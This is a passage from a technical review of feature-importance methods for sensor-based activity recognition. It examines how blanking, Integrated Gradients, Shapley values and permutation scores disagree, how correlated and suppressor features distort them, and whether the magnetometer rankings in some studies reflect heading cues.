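| Wrist magnetometer | 0.877 | 1.1% | Bottom three |
| Chest accelerometer | 0.881 | 22.2% | Third |
| Wrist gyroscope | 0.945 | 3.6% | Middle |
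| Chest electrocardiogram | 0.982 | 0.6% | Bottom three |
| Ankle gyroscope | 0.984 | 4.3% | Middle |

Blanking the ankle magnetometer cuts accuracy from 0.982 to 0.511, by far the largest drop, but the sensor ranks near the bottom under the other two methods. Its share of the attribution is 3.4% in the text of version 1 but 1.4% in that version's table. The shares in the text add up to 103.5% and those in the table to 100%, so 1.4% is almost certainly right. In the revised text, the sensor ranks sixth and the two magnetometers together account for about 2.5%.

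The choice of method matters for anyone designing a device. Version 1 recommends wrist and ankle accelerometers as a minimal set and credits them with about 89% of the attribution, but that figure includes the chest accelerometer. The revised version corrects it to about 67%. Neither version reports training a network on those two sensors alone, so the accuracy they would give is unknown.

Part of the disagreement may come from the samples. The researchers measured blanking on all 1,351 test windows, but they computed the global Integrated Gradients ranking on only 16, an average of fewer than two per activity, and the Shapley ranking on 32, with 20 random orders each. They also computed Integrated Gradients separately for each of the twelve activities, using up to 32 windows per activity. In those results, both magnetometers were prominent in jogging and running, and activities of this kind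 had the highest scores overall. This is hard to reconcile with the magnetometers' combined share of 2.5% in the global ranking, unless the 16 windows included few such activities or the two calculations differed in some other way.

To check whether the ranking was stable, the researchers drew 1,000 random resamples from the windows they had scored. The three accelerometers still ranked highest, while the ankle magnetometer fell in a middle group whose order was uncertain. Resampling shows how much the ranking depends on individual windows in the sample, but it cannot correct for activities missing from the sample.

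Another problem with the Shapley result is that the players are described as single features in version 1 but as whole sensors in the revised version. A window contains 11,500 separate readings, so these would be very different calculations. Since the reported ranking did not change, one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

### Gate or unfamiliar input

Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that the ankle magnetometer acts as a "gating" signal, one that adds little to the output on average but that the model needs to make its decision. They point out that Integrated Gradients adds up small changes on the way from the baseline to the window, while blanking measures the effect of removing a sensor entirely.

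The methods do differ in this way, but a strict gate should also have a high Shapley value. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 only if the gate sensor and at least one of two others are present. The gate's Shapley value is then 2/3, and the other two sensors have 1/6 each. More generally, if no sensor lowers the output and none can raise it without the gate, the gate's Shapley value is at least as high as any other sensor's. The low Shapley rank is therefore evidence against a strict gate, at least in the windows the researchers sampled.

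A weaker version of the idea, that the magnetometer is essential only for certain activities, could still be right. Blanking it reduced accuracy on jogging by about 100 percentage points and on running by 77, and a global average over few windows could hide those drops. Shapley values for jogging windows alone would help show whether this version is right.

A rival explanation is that the network was never trained on anything like the blanked inputs, in which each blanked channel was set to zero, its average after standardisation. When a leg swings during jogging, its angle to the earth's magnetic field keeps changing, and so do the magnetometer readings. In the blanked window, the three magnetometer readings stay constant for ten seconds, as if the leg were not turning, while the accelerometer on the same ankle still records jogging.

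This would also explain why Integrated Gradients gives a different result. It uses the same zero baseline, but moves all 23 channels towards their real values together. When the magnetometer signal is at half strength, the accelerometer signals are too, so the method never runs the network on a jogging window with only the magnetometer set to zero. Shapley sampling does, if the players are whole sensors and the baseline is also zero, but only in orders where the ankle magnetometer comes last, which is one in eight on average.

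The 47-point drop shows that the network would fail badly if the sensor got stuck at its average reading. It is much weaker evidence of how the network uses the magnetometer when the sensor works. A simple check would be to replace the magnetometer signal in each jogging window with one from another jogging window. If accuracy stayed high, the constant fill value would be the main cause of the original drop. If accuracy fell just as far, the network would depend on details that vary between jogging windows, such as the direction of travel or the timing of the steps.

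### What a plausible ranking can rule out

Kurniawan and colleagues also argue that the sensors that matter for each activity make biomechanical sense, and that this suggests the network learned physically meaningful features rather than artefacts of the dataset. The revised version repeats this argument and adds that the pattern is also evidence against spurious correlations.

This argument works only if a network that relied on artefacts would produce a less plausible ranking, and it might not. The ankle magnetometer, like the torso magnetometers in the agricultural study, responds both to the movement and to the direction a person faces. A network that used either signal would give the ankle magnetometer a high score for running, and a biomechanist would find the ranking plausible in both cases.

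The standard of plausibility is also loose. Blanking the ankle gyroscope slightly raised accuracy, from 0.982 to 0.984, although one might expect it to be among the most important sensors because it directly measures the swing of the lower leg in running. The researchers explained this as redundancy or noise. In the sitting class, blanking the wrist accelerometer lowered accuracy by about 55 percentage points, while Integrated Gradients put most weight on the chest and ankle accelerometers. The researchers considered both results biomechanically reasonable. Passing this test is weak evidence for a ranking if a different ranking can also pass it.

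Implausible importance scores are more informative than plausible ones. The preprint notes that heavy reliance on a channel with no biomechanical connection to the activity would be a warning sign. Plausible scores do not rule out reliance on a spurious cue, because the cue can come through a sensor that also measures the movement.

Sundararajan and colleagues distinguish artefacts of the data, of the network and of the explanation method, and claim that the axioms behind Integrated Gradients rule out only the last kind. If a network has learned a cue, a faithful explanation will give that cue a high score.

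### Other comparisons between methods

Tempel, Groos and colleagues compared SHAP with Grad-CAM on two networks that use skeleton data, which records the positions of joints and other body points over time. One network recognised everyday actions in NTU RGB+D, a collection of 56,880 recordings, and the other screened videos of 557 infants for signs of cerebral palsy. The two methods ranked the body points differently in both datasets. For example, at one moment as a person picked something up, SHAP emphasised the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM emphasised the left limbs.

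The researchers tested which ranking was more faithful by disturbing the parts of the network connected to the top-ranked body points, up to ten at a time. In all three everyday actions tested, disturbing the points chosen by Grad-CAM reduced accuracy more overall. Disturbing SHAP's points reduced it as much or more at first, but in the "pick up" action the effect levelled off after about six points. On the infant data, performance declined steadily with SHAP's ranking, while Grad-CAM gave a sharp decline from one layer and erratic results from another. That second layer picks out important moments and activates all the body points together, so it gives little information about which point matters.

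Both methods generally did better than a random choice of body points, so both rankings contained some information about the networks. The test cannot settle which is better, because its way of disturbing the network may favour Grad-CAM, as Tempel and colleagues acknowledge. They also averaged the scores for the everyday actions over the whole recording, which can hide a short but decisive movement. In practice, the choice may depend on computing time. On the infant data, Grad-CAM took 0.35 hours, while SHAP took 3.25 hours for one of the five runs it needed.

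Faithfulness tests also need a control of this kind. Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, tested Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM on the everyday actions by moving body points within the error range of the motion tracker. They found that faithfulness was not a reliable measure for every action. In their later SHAP study, Tempel and colleagues argue that the way the points were moved caused the problem, because moving the supposedly important points had much the same effect as moving random ones. Pellano and colleagues found that stability was more dependable. It measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations, but a method that gave every window the same ranking would be perfectly stable and could still be wrong about the model.

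LIME and SHAP agree more closely in another comparison across six smartphone datasets and four types of classifier. The researchers reduced each window to 24 features, each a mixture of many frequencies, and kept each person's data within one part of the split. Correlations between the two sets of scores were mostly strong or very strong. Rank correlations were lowest for nearest-neighbour classifiers and single decision trees on two of the datasets. The ordinary correlation stayed high in those cases too, because a few features with very large scores can dominate it even when the other features change rank.

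The researchers then removed features and retrained. Removing the lowest-ranked features had little effect on accuracy, except with single decision trees, where the results went up and down. Removing the highest-ranked ones usually reduced accuracy faster. But with a support vector machine on three of the datasets, accuracy fell at about the same rate whichever end of the ranking they started from, perhaps because the remaining features carried the same information. It is hard to picture what a mixture of frequencies represents, so nobody could favour a ranking in this comparison just because it looked reasonable.

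### What agreement between methods can show

Agreement between methods is more informative when they could easily have disagreed. Pellano and colleagues found that CAM and Grad-CAM gave almost identical explanations, but the two calculations are so closely related that this is little more than a check on the software. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are also related, although the revised MHEALTH preprint describes them as fundamentally different frameworks. Both divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline output among the inputs, and in a model that simply adds up the effects of its features, they give the same scores for the same baseline. Their agreement on the accelerometers makes a calculation error less likely, but a poor baseline can affect both.

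Agreement between methods is better evidence when they disturb the model in different ways, as Shapley values and retraining do. If a feature scores highly under both, the original model probably depends on it, and a model retrained without it cannot easily make up for the loss. The agreement does not show whether the feature reflects the activity itself or a cue that accompanies it.

Suppose everyone in a training set jogged in the same direction, and a classifier learned to compute its jogging score as

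0.9 × heading + 0.1 × step rhythm

with both features scaled so that a typical jogging window has the value 1 and the baseline is 0. Blanking, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give heading a score of 0.9 and step rhythm a score of 0.1. The methods agree perfectly, and their description of the model is correct. If the same person turned round and jogged back, so that the heading feature fell to 0, the score for jogging would drop from 1 to 0.1.

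## What correlation between features does to the scores

The jogging classifier had only two features, and each gave information the other didn't. Features from real sensors, such as the 561 in UCI HAR, overlap far more. Even the raw readings depend on each other. When a phone is still, any two of its accelerometer readings determine the size of the third.

Correlation between features can make a feature's score misleadingly low or high. It can also give a score to a feature that the model ignores, or to a sensor that records only noise.

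### Shared information lowers the score

Suppose a model predicts a number, such as walking speed, from p features. Each feature has a variance of 1 and a covariance of t with the outcome, and any two features have a correlation of c. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and equals their correlation if both have a variance of 1.) If all the quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the best model is a weighted sum in which every feature has the same weight, w. A feature's covariance with the outcome then comes partly from its own weight and partly from the weights of the p − 1 features correlated with it:

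t = w + (p − 1)cw, so w = t / (1 − c + pc)

As in the earlier comparison with retraining, shuffling a feature adds twice the variance of its contribution to the average squared error, which here is 2w². The permutation importance of each feature is therefore

2 × (t / (1 − c + pc))²

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved this formula and found that the scores from random forests followed it closely in simulations with 2 to 62 features. With t = 0.7, c = 0.9 and an outcome variance of 1, the results are:

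| Correlated features in the model | Score of each feature | Variation in the outcome that the model explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 53% |

The model predicts slightly better with five features than with one, but each of the five scores only about a twentieth as much as the single feature did. If the five features were different measures of tilt, the model could rely mainly on tilt even though none of them ranked near the top.

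A weaker feature can then score higher than either member of the pair in the table. For example, a feature that is independent of the others and has a covariance of only 0.4 with the outcome scores 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. Gregorutti and colleagues show the same reversal in a simulation with two features that each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and are correlated at 0.9, and four independent features that each have a covariance of 0.6. The pair at first ranked below the four weaker features. When the researchers removed one of the pair, the other ranked first.

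For this reason, they recommend recomputing the scores after each removal when the aim is to choose a small set of features. They tested this on a classification problem with 200 features, six of them informative. When only two features remained, the average error was 4.2% with recomputed scores and 23% with the original ranking.

Correlation can also raise the score. If two features both rise with the outcome but tend to move in opposite directions, the model needs both and gives each a larger weight than if they were independent. With t = 0.5 and c = −0.4, each scores 1.39, compared with 0.50 for independent features.

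The formula also does not apply directly to accuracy, because a shuffle reduces accuracy only if it changes the predicted label. This can make dilution even worse. Suppose a classifier has three identical features that are 1 in walking windows and 0 in sitting windows, and it predicts "walking" when at least two of them are 1. Shuffling any one feature never changes a label, so all three have an importance of zero, even though the classifier uses only these features and is always right.

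### Unfamiliar combinations can raise the score

Shuffling also pairs values that never occur together. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. With a waist-worn phone, shuffling one axis could give a motionless window 1 g on both the vertical and the front axis, which is impossible, as are some of the readings that blanking creates.

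The training data put no direct limit on what a model does with such inputs. Suppose two features, a and b, are both 0 in every sitting window and both 1 in every walking window, and the two activities are equally common. All three models below give the correct output for every recorded window. The scores show how much shuffling raises the average squared error:

| Model's output | Score of a | Score of b |
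|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2a − b | 2 | 0.5 |

The second model divides the importance between a and b, as in the dilution example. The third model's scores are higher because its output changes to 2 or −1 when a and b differ. Since a and b never differ in the recordings, those scores reflect only how the model behaves on data it will probably never receive.

Hooker and Mentch tested whether real training algorithms produce this kind of inflation. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and they correlated two of these at 0.9. They then trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases at a time. Without the correlation, all three types of model ranked the features correctly. With it, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked the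 correlated pair above the other three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

Even with the pair's weights reduced to 0.8, correlation could still raise its scores above those of features with a weight of 1. More data removed this inflation when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, some remained even with 5,000 cases.

A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a random forest. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Almost all the training data therefore lay along a diagonal, where both features were low or both were high. A random forest considers only some of the features at each split, so some trees split on x₂ as a substitute for x₁. This makes little difference along the diagonal. Shuffling x₂, however, creates many cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂. A tree that relies on x₂ for these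 cases predicts their outcome from training cases where both features were high. The prediction is too high because the outcome depends on x₁, and the error counts as importance for x₂.

In regions without training data, the outputs of neural networks vary widely from one trained network to the next, and this variation adds to the error after a feature is shuffled.

These findings are compatible with dilution because the two calculations hold different quantities constant. The dilution formula keeps each feature's covariance with the outcome at t, so the weights shrink as the correlation rises. Hooker and Mentch kept the weights constant, so the covariance rises with the correlation. For two features with a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, t equals 1 + c, and the formula gives a score of 2 at any correlation. Any rise above 2 comes from how the forest or network learns and extrapolates. Part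 of that rise may come from better learning inside the data, since Hooker and Mentch note that a forest makes more splits on a correlated pair whose effects add up.

In real sensor data, the score includes both effects, and a developer does not know which is larger. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for detecting extrapolation in random forests. It works as follows:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest.
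2. Shuffle one feature and follow each altered case to the leaf, or end point, that it reaches in every tree.
3. Measure the average distance between the case and the training cases in those leaves.
4. Do the same after shuffling the random column, which is independent of every other feature.
5. Test whether the distances for the feature differ from those for the random column by more than chance would explain.

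In a simulation with two features correlated at 0.75 and six independent ones, the p-values for the pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the others were well above 0.5. (A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.) The test also detected the pair sin θ and cos θ, with θ drawn at random from a full circle, which depend completely on each other but have a correlation of zero. Readings from two axes of a phone held still at different angles can be related in the same way, so a correlation table could miss a dependence that the test would detect.

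The evidence that the test identifies inflated scores is less direct. Foote and Krizanc treated conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among similar cases, as the true score. But a conditional score is lower than the ordinary score even when the model doesn't extrapolate. For a perfect linear model and a correlation of 0.75, it is 1 − 0.75² = 44% of the ordinary score. Some of the gap they attribute to inflation therefore comes from the difference between the two definitions of importance.

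The test depends on the leaves of trees, so it does not apply to neural networks. Distances also become less informative as features are added. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, the p-values for correlated features rose as the number of features increased from 10 to 250. UCI HAR has far more windows than these simulations had cases, but it also has 561 features. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few mixtures, each made from a small number of the originals, but the scores then apply to the mixtures rather than to the original features.

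### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Shapley values depend on how the software fills in absent features. For marginal Shapley values, it draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. For conditional Shapley values, it draws only values that fit the known features. For example, if the known features show that the chest is horizontal, the conditional method fills in movement readings typical of someone lying down, while the marginal method may fill in those of a runner.

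The two methods can disagree even for a model as simple as f = x₁. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 in the window:

| Known features | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, adding x₂ never changes the output, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores 1. In the conditional version, adding x₂ first raises the expected output by 0.9, because a high x₂ makes a high x₁ likely. Adding x₂ after x₁ changes nothing, so x₂ scores the average of 0.9 and 0, which is 0.45, and x₁ scores the remaining 0.55.

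Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the conditional version is a mistake. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number entered into a program. In the world, x₁ and x₂ may share a cause, but the program's output depends only on the numbers it receives. Changing the number entered for x₂ doesn't change the number for x₁, so the output of f = x₁ stays the same, and an explanation of the program should give x₂ no credit. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the correct ones to use.

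They also tested both versions on UCI HAR. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three, and compared the Shapley values with each feature's known contribution. They conclude that marginal values are the better choice. However, they defined the known contribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the marginal Shapley value in a linear model. The experiment therefore measures how far conditional values depart from that definition, without testing whether the definition is right.

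The main objection to marginal values is that, like shuffling, they require running the model on impossible inputs. In a walking window, where the correct output is 1 and the average is 0.5, the marginal scores for features a and b are 0.5 and 0 in the first of the three models, 0.25 and 0.25 in the second, and 1 and −0.5 in the third. The conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 in all three. Someone who cares only about windows that can occur may prefer the conditional scores, since the models are indistinguishable on those windows, but the marginal scores are needed to find out what happens when one sensor fails.

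Conditional values are also harder to compute, because the software has to estimate how the features depend on each other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. In the extreme case, where every feature has a different value in every window and the software uses only exact matches from the dataset, any single feature is enough to identify the window and its output. All features then get equal credit, even one made of random numbers.

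Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They compared the two versions in three settings:

- For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, which suits an applicant who wants to know what would change the model's decision.
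- For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking found more of the 40. The model was a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, and conditional values restored some credit to those others. A model that spread its weights more evenly also did better, even with marginal values.
- For a model that predicted deaths within five years, they left out body mass index. Its marginal value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because the model used related features such as waist circumference.

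The death-rate model shows why both scores can help a developer who is worried about compass heading. If heading is x₂ in the model f = x₁, its conditional score of 0.45 wrongly suggests that the classifier uses the magnetometer, but correctly indicates that x₁ carries much of the same information. Removing the magnetometer would therefore not necessarily remove the influence of heading. The marginal score shows only whether the classifier uses the magnetometer's readings. In June 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still described the choice between the two as a source of controversy, so anyone publishing a Shapley ranking needs to state which version they used.

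### A sensor that records only noise

A feature can also earn a high score without any association with the activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurement channels. One records the signal of interest plus a disturbance, and the other records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

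x₂ = d

The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s. It gives both channels weights of the same size, although x₂ contains no signal. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

The same situation could arise with a motion sensor on a train passenger's wrist. Suppose s is 1 when the arm is moving and −1 when it is resting, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the train's vibration. All four combinations are equally common. The wrist sensor reads s + d, which is 2, 0 or −2, and a second sensor on the seat reads only d. A wrist reading of 2 means the arm is moving and −2 means it is resting, but 0 could mean either, so the wrist sensor alone allows 75% accuracy. The seat sensor alone allows 50%, the same as guessing, and the two together allow 100%.

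Shuffling the seat sensor's readings lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so its importance is 0.25. The wrist sensor's importance is 0.5. Retraining without the seat sensor also lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, so this suppressor stays in the ranking even with retraining. These scores correctly show that the classifier needs the seat sensor, but it would be wrong to conclude that the sensor detects arm movements.

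A suppressor can get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average on x₁ but not on x₂, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Adding x₂ to x₁ raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92, although x₂ alone has a correlation of 0.04.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) list permutation importance, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP among the methods that can assign importance to suppressors. They argue that such scores are not a reliable way to check a model against expert knowledge, since an expert may reject a sound model for giving weight to a feature that seems irrelevant. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022)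 propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

That rule would exclude the seat sensor, but what else it excludes depends on how one tests for association. Testing each feature separately would also exclude the two on/off features from Ewald and colleagues, which predict the label perfectly together but not at all alone. Martin and Haufe (2026) agree in *cc-Shapley* that scoring features one at a time is not enough.

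Suppressors matter for the compass problem too. How a phone sits in a pocket may be unrelated to the activity, but it determines which axis records the swing of the leg. A feature that describes the phone's orientation can help the model correct for this. Its high score would then be justified, even though the feature is neither part of the activity nor a cue for it.

For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues find which channels contain the signal by multiplying the weights by the covariances of the channels. This gives each channel's covariance with the model's output, which in the train example is 1 for the wrist sensor and 0 for the seat sensor. These covariances don't show that the model needs the seat sensor, so they should accompany the weights rather than replace them.

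Martin and Haufe go further and build causal knowledge into the Shapley value. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood sugar, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

blood sugar = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

The expected blood glucose reading for a non-diabetic patient is 109 after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrates and 125 after one with 100 grams. A reading of 135 is therefore weaker evidence of diabetes after the larger breakfast. Ordinary conditional Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative score for this reason, as if eating more of them protected people from diabetes. The causal version treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand, and gives carbohydrates no importance.

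To do this, the researcher has to supply a diagram of what causes what, and the method assumes that the diagram includes every common cause. This assumption is hard to meet with activity data, where a missing cause might be the room in which everyone did the exercises.

### What the remedies give up

Conditional shuffling exchanges a feature's values only among windows in which the other features are similar. This avoids most impossible combinations, but it changes what the score measures, as Molnar and colleagues point out. The score now shows how much the model depends on the part of a feature that the others cannot predict. For a linear model with a feature of variance 1 and weight w, Hooker and Mentch give the conditional score as

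2w² × (variance of the feature when the others are known)

If there is only one other feature and the two have a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the conditional score is 19% of the ordinary score. If the two features are exact copies, the conditional score is zero, however heavily the model relies on them. In a dataset with as much duplication as UCI HAR, nearly every feature could have a conditional score close to zero.

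Conditional shuffling also takes a lot of computation. Foote and Krizanc describe it as effective for datasets of up to about 500 cases but impractical for much larger ones, and Gregorutti and colleagues say it is hard to use with several hundred features. To use it on raw signals, a researcher would need a model that can generate a realistic gyroscope recording to match a given accelerometer recording.

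Conditional permutation does not correct the scores of suppressors. In the train example, the seat sensor can still read either 1 or −1 when the wrist sensor reads 0. Shuffling the seat sensor's values among only those windows produces the same 25% error as an ordinary shuffle.

Retraining also avoids extrapolation, since the new model never has to handle an artificial combination. But it lowers the scores of features that can replace each other. Hooker and Mentch used data on hourly bike rentals to compare ordinary shuffling with shuffling a feature and then retraining the model. Temperature appeared important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining. They present this as an example of misleading permutation scores, but the new model may also have got much of the same information from other features, such as the season.

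Scoring correlated features as a group deals with dilution more directly. If the researcher shuffles all the correlated features in the first example together, keeping each window's set of values intact, the group scores 0.98 with one feature, 1.03 with two and 1.07 with five. The group's score rises and falls with how much the model explains, and the shuffle creates no impossible combinations of values within the group.

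Shuffling features as a group doesn't rank the features within it, and the researcher has to decide which features belong together. Grouping by physical sensor is useful for choosing hardware, but the accelerometer and gyroscope on the same ankle record the same steps, so shuffling only one of them still creates a mismatch between the two. Grouping by correlation can combine features from several sensors, but an ordinary correlation would miss related pairs like sin θ and cos θ. A group that includes everything that overlaps may contain most of the data.

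According to Hooker and Mentch, the most reliable way to find out whether features can replace each other is to remove or shuffle them in pairs and then retrain the model. The 561 features in UCI HAR form 157,080 pairs. If each new model took an hour to train, testing every pair would take about 18 years, so researchers have to choose a few pairs or groups to test.

The choice of method can change a score completely without showing whether a feature is a cue. Suppose the jogging classifier gets the heading from two magnetometers that always agree, and computes its score as

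0.45 × ankle heading + 0.45 × wrist heading + 0.1 × step rhythm

In a typical jogging window, blanking one magnetometer's heading reduces the output by 0.45, and blanking both reduces it by 0.9. Replacing one heading with a value consistent with the other doesn't change the output, so the conditional score is zero. All three results correctly describe the same model, and none of them would change if facing in that direction were really part of jogging.

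## How recording conditions become cues for the activity label

Heading can predict jogging only if the volunteers jogged in one direction and did their other activities in other directions. That depends on how the researchers ran the recording session. Most sessions follow a script, which can give each activity a different location, time in the session or sensor angle. A classifier then can't determine from the recordings which of these differences are part of the activity itself.

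A researcher can work out how much a condition gives away before training any classifier. Someone who knows only the condition does best by guessing the activity that is most common under it, so

accuracy from the condition alone = sum over c of P(c) × (share of the most common activity under c)

where c runs through the values of the condition, such as east and west, and P(c) is the share of windows recorded under each. Suppose half the windows show walking and half show jogging. If everyone walks east and jogs west, heading alone gives an accuracy of 100%. If 80% of the walking is eastward and 80% of the jogging westward, it gives 80%. If people do both activities equally often in each direction, it gives 50%, the same as guessing. A classifier that relies on heading could get a perfect score on the first dataset and do no better than chance on the last.

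### A harvesting course with a fixed direction

The agricultural study that Kundu and colleagues cite for the importance of torso magnetometers used a scripted course. Benos, Tsaopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Human Activity Recognition for Human–Robot Collaboration in Agriculture*, recorded 20 adults on a farm in central Greece. The aim was a harvesting robot that can recognise what a nearby worker is doing. Each run went as follows:

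1. Stand still until the start signal.
2. Walk 3.5 metres in a straight line.
3. Bend down to a crate.
4. Lift the crate.
5. Carry it back 3.5 metres.
6. Put it on the robot, at a height of 80 cm.

Each person did three runs with an empty 1.5 kg crate and three with a full crate weighing a fifth of their body mass, in random order. They wore motion units on the breastbone, the base of the neck, the lower back and both wrists. Each unit contained a three-axis accelerometer, a three-axis gyroscope and a three-axis magnetometer, for 45 channels in all. The researchers used video to label ten classes. Two were standing still and walking without a crate. The other eight were bending, lifting, walking and placing, each with an empty or a full crate.

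Their classifier, a tree ensemble called XGBoost, labelled 93% of the test windows correctly. They then ranked the channels with TreeSHAP by adding up each channel's average absolute scores over the ten classes.

Magnetometers supply 15 of the 45 channels but 12 of the top 20 in this ranking, where a random order would put six or seven. The top three channels were the y-axes of the magnetometers on the lower back, neck and chest. Benos and colleagues conclude that these channels capture core movements of the body. They explain that magnetometers register posture and rotation well and provide a reliable sense of "directionality and spatial orientation".

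The published protocol allows a different explanation, though this is an inference that the study did not test. Participants walked out without a crate and back with one. If the course always ran the same way, heading would perfectly separate walking without a crate from walking with one. With equal numbers of windows in each direction, a classifier using only heading would label 75% of the walking windows correctly, because it would get every outbound window right and have to guess only whether the crate was full on the way back.

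The other activities probably had a fixed direction too. People would naturally face outward while they stood waiting, bent down and lifted the crate, and face back towards the start while they put it on the robot. Benos and colleagues do not give the compass direction of the course or say whether it was the same in every session. If it changed between sessions, heading would be a weaker cue. They list sensor placement, noise, testing on recorded data and the limited range of people as limitations, but not the direction of travel.

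Adding up the scores over all classes would favour a cue like heading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ten classes are equally common. A model with no information then gives each a probability of 0.1. If heading shows that the wearer is facing back, the six outward classes fall to 0 and the other four rise to 0.25, so the absolute changes add up to 1.2. For an outward heading they add up to 0.8, and the average over all windows is 0.96.

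By comparison, a channel that shows only whether a lifted crate is full changes two probabilities by 0.5 each once the model has identified the activity as lifting. This happens only in lifting windows, which are a fifth of the total, so the combined change averages 0.2 per window. This estimate simplifies the full Shapley calculation, and TreeSHAP often works with raw scores instead of probabilities, so the actual numbers would differ. But a channel that divides the windows into two large groups can still receive credit in all ten classes at once.

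### Heading or torso tilt

A magnetometer also responds to tilt, so the ranking could reflect posture after all. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field points north and steeply downward. In central Greece, the horizontal part is roughly 26 microtesla (µT) and the downward part roughly 38. What a sensor on the torso reads depends on which way its axis points:

| Direction of the axis | Upright, facing north | Upright, facing south | Upright, facing east | Upright, facing west | Bent forward 90°, facing north |
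|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 26 | −26 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| To the right | 0 | 0 | −26 | 26 | 0 |
| Up along the spine | −38 | −38 | −38 | −38 | 26 |

An axis that points to the right works purely as a compass here. Turning from east to west changes its reading by 52 µT, while bending forward has no effect on it. An axis along the spine does the opposite, since it gives the same reading whichever way an upright person faces but changes a great deal when they bend. An axis that points forward registers both:

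reading = 26 × cos(heading) × cos(bend) + 38 × sin(bend)

If a person facing north bends forward by 30 degrees, the magnetometer's forward-axis reading rises from 26 to about 42 µT. If they turn to face south without bending, it falls to −26 µT. A decision tree can separate the two headings with a single threshold at zero.

The case for heading therefore depends largely on how the y-axis lay on the body, which Benos and colleagues do not describe in the text. If it ran along the spine, the top three channels mainly measured tilt, and the case is much weaker. Heading could still have contributed through other channels. The wrists can account for at most six of the 12 magnetometer channels in the top 20, so at least six came from the torso. Only three torso channels can run along the spine, so at least three of the torso channels in the top 20 did not.

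The torso accelerometers also measure tilt, through gravity, yet only one of their nine channels ranks in the top five for any activity. One possible explanation is that the classifier relies on heading, which an accelerometer cannot measure. But a moving torso may also be easier to track with a magnetometer, because jolts and steps disturb an accelerometer's reading of gravity but don't change the magnetic field.

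The separate rankings for each activity give a further clue. The directions in this table are the likely ones, given the order of the tasks:

| Activity | Likely direction | Magnetometer channels in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Out | 3 |
| Walking without a crate | Out | 4 |
| Bending to an empty or full crate | Out | 2 and 2 |
| Lifting an empty or full crate | Out | 2 and 3 |
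| Walking with an empty or full crate | Back | 4 and 4 |
| Placing an empty or full crate | Back | 5 and 5 |

Magnetometers take 12 of the 15 places in walking, where people stay nearly upright and change direction, but only 9 of the 20 in bending and lifting, where the torso tilts most. This is weak evidence that they matter mainly because they measure heading rather than tilt. Gyroscopes measure the trunk's rotation directly, so they may take places in bending and lifting that would otherwise go to magnetometers. Counting places also ignores the size of the scores.

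The errors also fit both explanations. Most of them confused an empty crate with a full one during the same activity, and heading cannot be used to tell these apart. The classifier correctly identified 97% of the windows of walking without a crate, but it could have done this from the arms, which swing freely when they aren't holding a crate. The right wrist's accelerometer is in the top five for all three kinds of walking, so the model probably made some use of this difference.

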